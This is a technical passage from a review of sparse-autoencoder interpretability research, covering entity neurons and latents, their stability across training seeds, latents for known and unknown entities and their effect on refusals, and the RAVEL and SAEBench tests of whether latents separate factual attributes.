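The model may have no single neuron that matches an entity latent. Templeton and colleagues took a random sample of latents from the 1-million-latent dictionary and, for each one, searched earlier layers for the neuron whose activity correlated with it most strongly. For 82% of the latents, the highest correlation was 0.3 or lower, so most latents are not copies of neurons.

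Some models seem to have neurons for particular entities. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, call them entity cells, after the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. The neurons are in the MLPs, where each one detects a pattern in the token's state and adds a fixed vector to that state.

They looked for the cells with prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every MLP neuron's activation at the last token of the name. To make neurons comparable, they subtracted each neuron's mean activation over 399 general prompts and divided by its standard deviation, which gives a normalised activation $z$. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, a neuron's stability score for an entity is

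$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

where both are taken over the prompts about that entity. The score is high if the neuron responds strongly and by about the same amount whatever the prompt asks. The neuron with the highest score is the candidate cell.

For 200 popular people, places, films and other entities, 99% of the candidates in Qwen2.5-7B were in layers 0 to 5 of the model's 28. The two exceptions were for "Power" and "Saw", which are also ordinary words. The concentration in early layers fits the finding by Geva and colleagues that early MLPs fill in information about a subject at the last token of its name.

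Yona and colleagues then multiplied each candidate's activation by a negative number to see whether the model forgot the entity. For the Obama cell, a factor of −3 cut the model's score for recalling facts about him from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 candidates, 131 passed this test, which required a large drop in recall for the matching entity without general damage to the model. Flipping the sign is harsher than setting the activation to zero because it pushes the state in the opposite direction, so it is weaker evidence that the model needs the cell for recall.

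In the injection test, they replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the state at "X" to an average over many entities. They then activated the entity's cell at that token. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, the right answer was among the top five next tokens 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated a different entity's cell or no cell. They chose the injection strength separately for each entity, which they say may make the result look better than a fixed strength would.

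Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same cell. "FBI" and its full form also shared a cell, as did "Paris" in several scripts. After the model was further trained to follow instructions, the top cell was unchanged for 190 of the 200 entities. However, some pairs of entities share a cell: Japan and the Empire of Japan, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy and Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, so these cells may respond partly to that word, as a latent for a word would.

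The results were weaker in other models. Each row of the table starts from the same 200 entities:

| Model | Cells that passed the ablation test | Of these, passed the injection test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In the four models outside the Qwen family, the candidates were also spread over more layers and tended to lie deeper. Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity, which makes the ranking unstable because two activations can be almost equal by chance. If the standard deviation of two numbers is taken as half their difference, activations of 10 and 10.1 give a score of about 2,000, while activations of 20 and 24 give 242. A method that looks for one neuron could also miss entities that a model represents with several.

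All 200 entities are famous, so the study provides little evidence about rare ones. There are probably too few early neurons for every entity to have its own. The neuron numbers in the study's list run to nearly 19,000 per layer, or about 114,000 neurons across the first six layers, and those neurons must have other functions too.

Selective firing on a name is also weak evidence that the model depends on a latent. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained a dictionary on GPT-2 small using sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives the other something. The model has to predict the recipient's name. Some latents fired much more when a particular name was the answer. Ablating one of them reduced the model's preference for the right name by about 0.7, compared with an average preference of 3.73. With fifteen ablated at once, the model still chose correctly on 98%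 of prompts. Latents for well-known people might behave differently, because these latents represent first names at the end of a sentence, and GPT-2 small has no facts to recall about the people in these prompts.

### Whether the same latents appear in a second training run

Training a dictionary starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. If an entity latent appears with one seed but not with another, it is harder to argue that it reflects something in the model. No study has tested separately whether entity latents recur across seeds, but several have tested this for latents in general.

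Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries with 131,000 latents on an MLP of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the latents were shared between seeds. Dictionaries that used ReLU and an L1 penalty, like those for Claude 3 Sonnet, were more stable across seeds than TopK dictionaries, even at the same sparsity.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents each on layer 7 of GPT-2, varying only the starting weights. For every latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries had a latent with nearly the same decoder direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of them. About 52% of latents had a match in at least 95% of the other dictionaries,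 and about 10% had one in at most 5%.

Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They also tended to respond to the form of the text, and automatic explanations mentioned substrings for 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of stable latents. Stable latents more often represented phrases or broader meanings. Entity latents fire rarely, which suggests that they would be unstable, but they respond to meaning, which suggests that they would be stable.

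These dictionaries probably contain few entity latents to test. If the threshold found for Claude 3 Sonnet also holds for GPT-2, a concept would need to appear about once in 16,000 tokens to have an even chance of getting a latent in a dictionary of this size. Few people or places are mentioned that often. With 131,000 latents, the threshold would be about once in 131,000 tokens, which would still leave out most names.

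Common latents also seem more stable across dictionary widths. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of different widths on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the latents in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents, and more common latents were more likely to have one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that frequent and clear latents tend to recur across seeds, while rare or context-specific ones vary, and that often fewer than half stay the same. Latents for most entities fire rarely, so the evidence on the whole suggests many of them would not recur.

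A latent that fails to recur across training runs may still correspond to something in the model. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of different dictionaries covered much the same subspace, meaning the set of directions they can be combined to form, even when the individual latents did not match. They reproduced this with artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a shared two-dimensional plane. Those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run. Something similar could happen with closely related entities. If a model represents the London boroughs using a few shared dimensions, one training run might produce a latent for Hackney and another a latent for some mixture of boroughs.

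At the frequency threshold, a name has a 50% chance of having a latent, which could be explained in two ways. Whether a name gets a latent may depend on the random seed, so that a name at the threshold gets one in about half of all training runs. Or half the names at that frequency may always get one and the other half never, perhaps because the model represents some of them more distinctly. Templeton and colleagues trained one dictionary at each width, so their curves fit either explanation. Repeating the test for cities or elements on several dictionaries that differ only in their seed would distinguish the two explanations.

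## Latents shared by many entities: categories and familiarity

A town that appears once in 50 million tokens is too rare to have a 50% chance of getting its own latent in any of the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. But a thousand such towns together appear about once in 50,000 tokens, well above the frequency needed for a 50% chance even in the smallest dictionary. These thresholds come from tests on single words and may not apply exactly to categories, but they suggest that a dictionary should learn latents for broad groups before it learns latents for most of their members. Consistent with this, the two category latents that Templeton and colleagues examined most closely, one for tourist attractions and one for transit infrastructure, come from the smallest dictionary, which has 1 million latents.

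Names can also share a latent for reasons unrelated to category. Ferrando and colleagues found some latents that fire on names the model recognises and others that fire on names it doesn't, whether the name belongs to a film, a city or a basketball player.

### Telling a category from a word or a context

The tourist attractions latent responds to the Eiffel Tower, the Tower of Pisa, the Golden Gate Bridge and the Sistine Chapel. No word appears in all four names, so the latent cannot be responding to a single word. The transit latent responds to trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes. It also fires weakly on repair instructions about which through-holes to use, so "transit infrastructure" may be slightly too narrow a label. Claude 3 Opus rated the strong activations of both latents as fitting their labels well. When Templeton and colleagues held the transit latent at five times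 its maximum activation, the model mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have.

A latent for the context is harder to rule out, because monuments often appear in travel writing. A latent for travel writing would fire on many of the same texts. To separate the two, a researcher can put members of the category in unusual contexts and non-members in typical ones:

| Test text | Category latent (monuments) | Word latent ("tower") | Context latent (travel writing) |
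|---|---|---|---|
| A physics problem about a ball dropped from the Eiffel Tower | Fires | Fires | Silent |
| A physics problem about a ball dropped in the Sistine Chapel | Fires | Silent | Silent |
| A travel guide's entry on a bakery | Silent | Silent | Fires |
| A review of a tower computer | Silent | Fires | Silent |

The texts should also come from many different documents. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. Some of these seem to stand for whatever the current text is about. For example, a pair of latents at layer 12 appeared to track facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare and a press conference in another.

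Sun and colleagues checked this by steering with such latents and having a language model classify which of two concepts the continuation fitted. For the pairs that worked best, the model labelled 2–5% of cases unclear when its examples of the concepts came from the same text, and 53–80% when they came from other texts. Someone who looked at only one article could easily mistake such a latent for a casino latent.

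Other frequent latents respond to a token's part of speech or its position in a sentence. On a list of cities in a fixed sentence, such as "I once visited Lyon", they could fire on every name and look like "city" latents with perfect recall. Testing the same sentence with names of people, foods and films would show that they also fire on other categories.

### Precision and recall on a list of entities

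Once a researcher has a list of members and non-members, a latent can be scored like any other classifier. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) does this with artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, so the right answer is always available. It matches each latent to the feature it fits best and computes precision, recall and their harmonic mean, the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

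A latent that fires only on Paris has a precision of 1 for both "Paris" and "city". On a list of 500 cities, its recall for "city" is 0.002, so its F1 is about 0.004, compared with 1 for "Paris". F1 therefore favours the right level of the hierarchy, while precision alone cannot separate the two.

For a real model, a database of facts can supply the labels, but a latent's precision depends on the mix of names in the test. Suppose a latent fires on 90% of cities and on 5% of other names. On a list of 500 cities and 500 other names, it fires on 450 cities and 25 others, so its precision is 0.95. If one in twenty names in ordinary text is a city, then among 1,000 such names it fires on 45 cities and about 48 others, so its precision is just under 0.5. Its recall is 0.9 in both cases.

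Templeton and colleagues did not report recall for the tourist attractions latent. They note that a latent may represent something more specific than its label and so miss many cases that fit the label. They expect this problem to be worse for abstract concepts. A category latent can also miss members that have their own entity latent, an effect called feature absorption.

### How Ferrando and colleagues found latents for known and unknown names

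Ferrando and colleagues had to measure recall on lists of names, because their search for latents depended on it. They took four types of entity from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and used templates to ask Gemma 2 2B and 9B about their attributes:

| Type | Number of entities | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball players | 7,487 | Birthplace, birth date, teams |
| Films | 10,895 | Director, screenwriter, release date, genre, duration, cast |
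| Cities | 7,904 | Country, population, elevation, coordinates |
| Songs | 8,448 | Artist, album, publication year, genre |

The study counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right, counted it as unknown if the model got all of them wrong, and discarded it if the model got exactly one right. The comparison of the model's answers with Wikidata allowed for small differences in spelling. The study split the remaining entities into training (50%), validation (10%) and test (40%) sets.

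They passed the state at each name's last token through the Gemma Scope dictionary for every layer. For a latent $j$ and an entity type $t$, let $r_{j,t}^{\text{known}}$ be the share of known names on which the latent fires, and $r_{j,t}^{\text{unknown}}$ the share of unknown names. The separation scores are

$$s_{j,t}^{\text{known}} = r_{j,t}^{\text{known}} - r_{j,t}^{\text{unknown}}, \qquad s_{j,t}^{\text{unknown}} = r_{j,t}^{\text{unknown}} - r_{j,t}^{\text{known}}$$

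The first term of each score is the latent's recall and the second is its false positive rate. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and a score of 0 means the latent fires equally often on both groups. Unlike precision, the score does not depend on how many names of each kind are in the test.

To find latents that work for every type, they gave each latent its lowest score over the four types and chose the latent with the highest result:

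$$\text{known-entity latent} = \arg\max_j \, \min_t \, s_{j,t}^{\text{known}}$$

They chose the unknown-entity latent in the same way. For example, a latent that scores 0.9 on players, films and songs but 0.1 on cities ranks below one that scores 0.5 on all four, even though the first has a higher average. They also excluded latents that fired on more than 2% of random tokens in a large text collection, which removes latents that would fire on almost anything.

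In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the scores of the best latents rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. The lowest score across types followed a similar pattern, so latents that work for all four types are mostly in the middle layers. The main experiments used two latents from slightly later layers, 13 (known) and 15 (unknown).

The known-entity latent fires on "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", while the unknown-entity latent fires on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The latents also seemed to respond to familiarity in general on sentences that a language model wrote about companies, artworks and invented places. Since the dictionary was trained without labels for what the model can recall, the distinction between known and unknown entities must already be present in the model's states.

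### What steering changes

The dictionaries come from the base version of Gemma 2, which only continues text. Ferrando and colleagues tested the latents on the chat version, whose further training encourages it to decline questions it can't answer. They call this kind of refusal knowledge refusal, to distinguish it from refusing harmful requests.

They took 100 questions about unknown entities and steered at the last token of the name and at the tokens that follow the question. Adding the unknown-entity direction raised refusals in Gemma 2 2B to nearly 100% for all four entity types. Adding the known-entity direction lowered them slightly. As a control, they steered with ten random latents at the same layer and strength.

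When asked about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, the unsteered model declined to answer. Adding the known-entity direction caused it to make up an answer. The model's behavior does not always change smoothly with steering strength. Asked where Leo Barnhorst was born, it answered "Berlin" without steering and declined at strengths from 200 to 400. At 500 it called him a professional soccer player, at 600 it declined again, and at higher strengths its text began to break down.

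They also edited the model's weights so that no part of it could write along the unknown-entity direction. For a weight matrix $W$ whose rows are vectors added to the residual stream, and a direction $d$ of length one, the edit is

$$W^{\text{new}} = W - W d\, d^{\top}$$

This subtracts the part of each row that lies along $d$. Refusals fell sharply. The edit applies at every layer and token, so it also removes anything else the model writes along this direction.

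Steering also affected the attention heads that carry attributes from the name to the end of the prompt. Two such heads, in layers 18 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B, normally attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction at a known name reduced this attention, and adding the known-entity direction at an unknown name increased it. Ferrando and colleagues compared each effect with that of ten random latents, over 100 prompts. The table shows how many of the ten comparisons were statistically significant in the expected direction:

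| Model | Known-entity latent raises attention | Unknown-entity latent lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In Gemma 2 9B, the second-best unknown-entity latent did better, with nine of ten. The refusal results were also weaker in the larger models. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the unknown-entity direction raised refusals and editing the weights lowered them, but adding the known-entity direction did not lower them.

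*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes a related circuit in which the model declines to answer by default and features for known entities suppress that default. If this is right, the model needs no special signal to decline a question about an invented name, because nothing turns the default off. Such a circuit could also produce false answers when a name is familiar enough to suppress the default but the model lacks the relevant fact.

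### Whether the latents matter at their ordinary strength

Steering at the published strength takes a latent far outside its normal range. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested whether the same two latents in Gemma 2 2B have an effect at naturally occurring values.

They first confirmed the original results. On 800 test entities, the known-entity latent separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.874, and the unknown-entity latent with 0.745. The AUROC is the chance that a latent ranks a random known name and a random unknown name in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5. On 400 questions about unknown entities, steering with the unknown-entity latent at a strength of 400 raised the share left unanswered from 33.0% to 79.0%. Matching strings in the answers, as Ferrando and colleagues did, would have put this share at 92.3%.

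Before steering, the unknown-entity latent's score at the name had a median of 4.8 and a maximum of 31.7. Adding 400 times the latent's decoder direction raised the score by about 113, because the dot product of that direction with the latent's encoder weights is 0.2825. This brought the median to about 118, nearly four times the highest score without steering.

On 400 new questions, Che and Li set the latent at the name's last token, and only there, to chosen values:

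| Value of the unknown-entity latent | Questions the model did not answer |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 37.0% |
| 15.5 (about the 95th percentile of natural values) | 38.5% |
| 117.8 (the value reached by published steering) | 49.0% |

The 1.5-point increase at the natural value is within the margin of error. Even the extreme value added only 12 points, compared with 46 for the published method, which also steers the tokens after the name, so much of the published effect probably comes from those later tokens.

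Che and Li also swapped the latents' values within 148 matched pairs of questions, one about a known entity and one about an unknown entity. The model left the questions about unknown entities unanswered 27.7 percentage points more often. They measured what share of this gap appeared when they copied the value from the unknown name into the question about the known one (installation), and what share disappeared when they copied it the other way (removal).

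To see whether the problem lay in the latents or in the idea of familiarity, they did the same with a direction that they obtained without a dictionary, by subtracting the average state at known names from the average at unknown ones or the reverse. In Llama 3.1 8B they used 400 pairs:

| What they swapped | Installation | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
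| Known-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Average difference, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Average difference, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |

None of the latents' four effects was clearly different from zero. An installation share of 0.12 amounts to only about 3 of the 27.7 points. In Gemma, removing the average difference closed most of the gap, so the model seems to use information about familiarity at this token, but most of that information lies outside these two latents.

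A low removal share is weak evidence that a model doesn't use a direction or latent. In Llama, installing the direction reproduced 89% of the gap, so later layers can respond to it, yet removing it changed little. Che and Li suggest that other components may compensate when one token's state changes, which could also happen with the two latents. Swapping values at one token is also a much narrower intervention than editing the weights everywhere, so these results are compatible with the large fall in refusals after the weight edit.

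Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, also found a latent that detected invented entities but did not control refusal, in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They asked the model about 50 real entities and 50 invented ones, for example asking for the capital of "Norlandia". The latent, at layer 22, fired on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones. Multiplying its activation by up to 50 did not change how often the model refused. The latent's position may partly explain this, since a change at layer 22 can't affect the attention heads in layers 18 and 20 that Ferrando and colleagues studied.

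Galeone and colleagues also compared the direction that best separated real names from invented ones with a direction that made the model refuse. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.12. From layer 5 onwards, a probe could perfectly separate real and invented names, so the model had this information but did not necessarily use it to refuse.

Detection has been more reliable than control in other models too. Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, replicated the pattern on Qwen3.6-27B, where the best single latent had an AUROC of 0.814. A linear probe's score of 0.887 was not significantly better. According to Che and Li, Vicentino's steering with a single latent did not make the model better at declining the right questions, and ablating several latents increased false answers. However, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, in *Where Confabulation Lives*, used sparse projections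 to find directions related to made-up facts about unknown entities, and report that steering with them changes the model's behaviour.

### Familiarity, frequency and knowledge

Ferrando and colleagues interpret the latents as a form of self-knowledge, with varying confidence. One version of their abstract reads "This suggests that models might have self-knowledge", while the version in the proceedings of the ICLR machine learning conference reads "This shows that models can have self-knowledge". They add that this ability may be specific to recalling facts. However, a latent could separate their two groups of names without tracking whether the model can recall facts about them.

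The labels are one source of doubt, as Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge. A model can guess a song's genre or a city's country without knowing the song or the city. If it guessed each attribute independently with a 20% chance of being right, it would get at least two right for about 10% of players, who have three attributes, and about 34% of films, which have six. Conversely, a model might know a good deal about a town but not its population, elevation or coordinates. Some of a latent's apparent errors may therefore be errors in the labels.

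Using invented names avoids this problem. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), which uses recognition latents in a method for making models forget, takes made-up people such as "Jaime Vasquez" as its unknown entities. But invented names can look different from real ones. Galeone and colleagues could tell them apart with 83% accuracy from the length of the name token's vector before the first layer. Their strongest reply to this concern is that one attention head also separated common real entities from obscure ones, with an AUROC of 0.993. Spelling may still influence the latents of Ferrando and colleagues, whose unknown-entity latent fires on "Michael Joordan", a misspelling of a famous name.

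A related possibility is that the latents track how predictable the tokens are, since a model can more easily guess the end of a familiar name. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on a large collection of web text. In all three models, the correlation between a latent's activation and the probability the model assigned to the token was below 0.07. The unknown-entity latents did tend to fire on modestly less predictable tokens.

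How often a name appears in the training data is harder to separate from knowledge, because a model usually knows more about things that text mentions often. Ferrando and colleagues checked the latents on 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended:

| Model | Unknown-entity latent fires | Known-entity latent fires |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
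| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13.4% |

The latents mostly respond as expected, but new songs are both unknown and rare as names, so either property could explain the responses. In the Gemma models, the unknown-entity latents miss almost half of the titles, though some titles may have been ordinary phrases or names of older songs.

Che and Li came closer to separating the explanations by comparing two names for one thing, such as the video game "Battlefield Play4Free" and its abbreviation "BFP4F". Over 500 pairs, the common name activated the known-entity latent more strongly, and the model's accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher with it. The latent therefore responds to the name as well as to the thing it names, but because accuracy also rose, the latent could still be tracking how much the model can recall from the name.

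Copying the latent's value from the common name to the rare one lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, while copying the whole state at that token raised it by 10.6 points. The state at the common name therefore contained the useful facts, and the latent was at most a sign that they were there. A more direct test would use equally frequent names that differ in how many facts the model can recall about them, and check whether the latent still separates them.

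Recognising an entity is also different from being able to answer a particular question about it. Ferrando and colleagues searched separately for latents that predict mistakes, using a token between the question and the answer and excluding questions the model declined to answer. In the chat version of Gemma 2B, an earlier model, the best latent separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it fires on statements that something is undisclosed or uncertain, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

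## Latents for single attributes, and tests of whether they separate

When Claude 3 Sonnet answered a question about Kobe Bryant, separate latents for California, Los Angeles and the Lakers affected its answer. If dictionaries generally separate facts like this, the token "Paris" should activate different latents for the city's country, continent and language, and a scientist's name should activate different latents for birthplace, field and gender.

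Latent labels can't show whether the model uses a separate latent for each attribute. A latent labelled "France" could fire on "Paris" while the model gets the country from the "Paris" latent. A better test is to change one fact about Paris and check whether the others stay the same.

### Why an entity latent fails the test

Suppose a dictionary represents "Paris" with a single latent and "Tokyo" with another. To make the model answer as if Paris were in Japan, a researcher can switch off the Paris latent at the last token of "Paris" and switch on the Tokyo latent. The model should then give Japan as the country, but also Asia as the continent and Japanese as the language, because its state is now the one for Tokyo. No setting of these two latents changes only the country.

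Adding attribute latents may not be enough if the entity latent also carries the facts, as the LeBron James latent seems to do with his team and home town. Suppose the Paris latent raises the score of "France" over "Japan" by 3, and a France latent raises it by another 2. Replacing the France latent with an equally strong Japan latent lowers the total from 5 to 3 − 2 = 1, so the model still answers "France", even though the France latent has the right label and affects the score.

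### How RAVEL scores a set of latents

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) turned this kind of swap into a benchmark, *RAVEL*. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with 563 to 3,552 entities of each type. For each city, it includes the country, continent, language, timezone, latitude and longitude. When they test a model, they keep the entities and prompts on which it is most accurate, so that few swaps fail because the model doesn't know the facts.

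One test of a set of latents $S$, chosen to represent a target attribute such as country, goes as follows:

1. Take a base prompt that asks about one entity, such as "Paris is in the country of", and a source prompt that mentions another, such as "Tokyo is a large city".
2. Run the model on both prompts and pass the state at the last token of each name through the dictionary's encoder.
3. At "Paris", replace the activations of the latents in $S$ with their activations at "Tokyo". Leave all other latents as they were.
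4. Decode the result, put it in place of the state at "Paris", and let the model finish the base prompt.

The new state is

$$x_{\text{new}} = c + \sum_{i \notin S} f_i^{\text{base}} d_i + \sum_{i \in S} f_i^{\text{source}} d_i$$

The set $S$ is the same for every pair of cities, so a set for "country" needs the latents for France, Japan and every other country in the test. Two scores then measure the result. Cause is the share of prompts about the target attribute on which the model gives the source's value. Iso, short for isolation, is the share of prompts about the other attributes on which the model keeps the base's value, averaged over those attributes. The final score is their average:

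$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

For example, take Paris as the base, Tokyo as the source and country as the target, with continent and language as the other attributes. The table shows the answers the benchmark wants and three possible outcomes:

| Question about Paris | Wanted | Swap the entity latents | Swap nothing | Swap latents that carry both country and language |
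|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Japan | Japan | France | Japan |
| Continent | Europe | Asia | Europe | Europe |
| Language | French | Japanese | French | Japanese |
| Cause | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Iso | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Disentangle | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Swapping everything and swapping nothing both score 0.5, so a score near 0.5 shows no separation. The separate Cause and Iso scores distinguish the two cases.

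The test's target answers put Paris in both Japan and Europe, which is impossible because a city's country fixes its continent. If the model works out the continent from the country after the intervention, even a perfect country latent would change the continent to Asia, which lowers its score. A score of 1 is possible only if the state at "Paris" already stores the two facts separately. Huang and colleagues accept that some attributes may not be separable in a given model, and regard this as a finding about how the model stores knowledge.

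The benchmark's Entity version tests on new cities, and its Context version tests on the cities used to choose $S$ but with new prompt wording. The Entity version favours latents that many cities share, because the training examples cannot show that a latent for one unseen city belongs in $S$.

### The first results, on Llama 2

Huang and colleagues compared a sparse dictionary with seven other methods on Llama2-7B. The dictionary had 16,384 latents and used a ReLU and an L1 penalty. Its training data for each entity type came from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences, far less text than the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries were trained on. To choose $S$, they trained a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the latents and kept the latents with large enough weights.

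Several of the other methods learn from swaps. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a set of directions in the state and adjusts them until swapping the state's components along them gives the source's answer. Differential binary masking (DBM) does the same with a choice of neurons. The multi-task versions, MDAS and MDBM, also train the swap to leave the other attributes alone. The table gives the average Disentangle score over the five entity types, in percent:

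| What the method swaps | Entity | Context |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components (the directions of greatest variation) | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Latents of the sparse dictionary | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Directions that a linear probe reads | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Neurons (DBM) | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Neurons (MDBM) | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Directions (DAS) | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Directions (MDAS) | 60.1 | 65.6 |

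Leaving the state alone would score about 48, because the model answers about 95% of these prompts correctly and half of 95 is 47.5. On average, then, the dictionary did no better than doing nothing. The results for cities show how this came about. These are from the Entity version, again in percent:

| Target | Dictionary: Cause | Dictionary: Iso | MDAS: Cause | MDAS: Iso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
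| Country | 70.0 | 40.4 | 65.6 | 82.7 |
| Continent | 15.2 | 82.5 | 69.2 | 92.1 |
| Language | 5.0 | 91.8 | 51.7 | 86.4 |
| Timezone | 13.6 | 91.1 | 62.4 | 92.9 |
| Latitude | 17.4 | 92.1 | 47.6 | 91.4 |
| Longitude | 21.2 | 93.3 | 46.0 | 93.1 |

The country latents changed the country on 70% of prompts, but they also changed the other attributes more often than not, much as swapping an entity latent would. The sets for the other five attributes had very little effect. For each attribute, Huang and colleagues report the set size with the highest total score. If larger sets disturb every attribute, this rule will select a set that has almost no effect.

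The dictionary did better on one attribute of Nobel laureates, their gender. Its gender latents had a Cause of 63.7% and an Iso of 71.3%, compared with 78.0% and 93.4% for MDAS. Gender has few values, and each applies to many laureates, so latents for it should form early. Few laureates share a birth year, and even MDAS changed it correctly on only 2.0% of prompts about unseen laureates. A person's birth year may therefore have no direction that can be found from other people's names, and a latent for it is unlikely at most names.

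The supervised methods also showed which attributes the model represents separately. Language and continent separated well, but none of the five supervised methods Huang and colleagues used could separate country from language, or latitude from longitude, as well. When they trained DAS without any penalty for side effects, swapping the continent directions changed the timezone 62% of the time, but MDAS greatly reduced such effects. Country determines continent but not language, yet country was harder to separate from language than from continent, so a logical link between two attributes doesn't determine whether they separate.

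The layer also affects the result. In Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, MDAS could change the country fairly reliably from layer 8 onward, but Iso for this swap was only about 0.5 at layer 8. It rose to about 0.8 at layer 16, where the total score peaked. A dictionary at an early layer could fail the test because the model has not yet separated the facts.

### Country and continent in GPT-2 small

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, gave dictionaries an easier version of the test. They used only two attributes, country and continent, and only cities whose name is a single token and whose country and continent the model gives correctly. This left 40 cities, and so 1,600 swaps (40 × 40) for each attribute. They split the swaps into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, so the test didn't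 require the latents to work on new cities.

They tested four public dictionaries from three sources. One was a TopK dictionary from OpenAI and one was a standard ReLU dictionary by Joseph Bloom. The other two came from Apollo Research, which trained them "end to end", meaning that the loss also penalises changes in the model's output. A learned mask chose the latents to swap. Neurons served as the baseline, and DAS as an estimate of the best possible result. In each cell of the table, the first number is for swapping the country and the second for swapping the continent. The last two columns give the model's accuracy when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the state and nothing else changes. All numbers are percentages:

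| What the method swaps | Score, layer 1 | Score, layer 5 | Accuracy from the reconstruction, layer 1 | Accuracy from the reconstruction, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions (DAS) | 94 / 96 | 94 / 96 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Neurons | 71 / 72 | 73 / 72 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| OpenAI dictionary | 73 / 73 | 70 / 70 | 95 / 95 | 88 / 90 |
| Bloom dictionary | 43 / 45 | 64 / 62 | 56 / 47 | 77 / 86 |
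| Apollo, end to end | 54 / 52 | 44 / 39 | 67 / 35 | 83 / 61 |
| Apollo, end to end with later layers | 59 / 57 | 44 / 40 | 1 / 0 | 84 / 76 |

Only the OpenAI dictionary did about as well as the neurons, and none of the dictionaries came close to DAS. The DAS results show that GPT-2 small represents country and continent in separate directions at these layers, so a dictionary could in principle have had separate latents for them.

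A score of about 72 may also overstate the separation. At layer 1, swapping the OpenAI dictionary's country latents gave the right new country on 95% of prompts and kept the old continent on 51%. Swapping its continent latents kept the old country on 97% and gave the new continent on 49%. The 1,600 swaps include pairs of cities on the same continent, for which the old and new continents are the same. If about half the pairs are like this, swapping the whole state would produce the first result, and swapping nothing would produce the second. The neuron masks fit this reading, since at layer 1 they swapped 89% of the neurons for country and only 12% for continent.

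### SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) included RAVEL among the eight evaluations in *SAEBench*, which they applied to more than 200 dictionaries. They trained seven designs on the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, at three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and with L0 from 20 to about 1,000.

Their version of RAVEL uses country, continent and language for cities, and country of birth, field and gender for Nobel laureates. It keeps the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which the model is most accurate. It replaces the linear classifier of Huang and colleagues with a mask over the latents, trained on 7,000 swaps. Half of these train the mask to change the target attribute, and half train it to leave the others unchanged. They test the mask on another 3,000 swaps.

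The mask should select latents better than the classifier does, because it is trained on the effects that the benchmark measures. To estimate the best possible score, Karvonen and colleagues trained MDAS together with a mask and reached 0.87.

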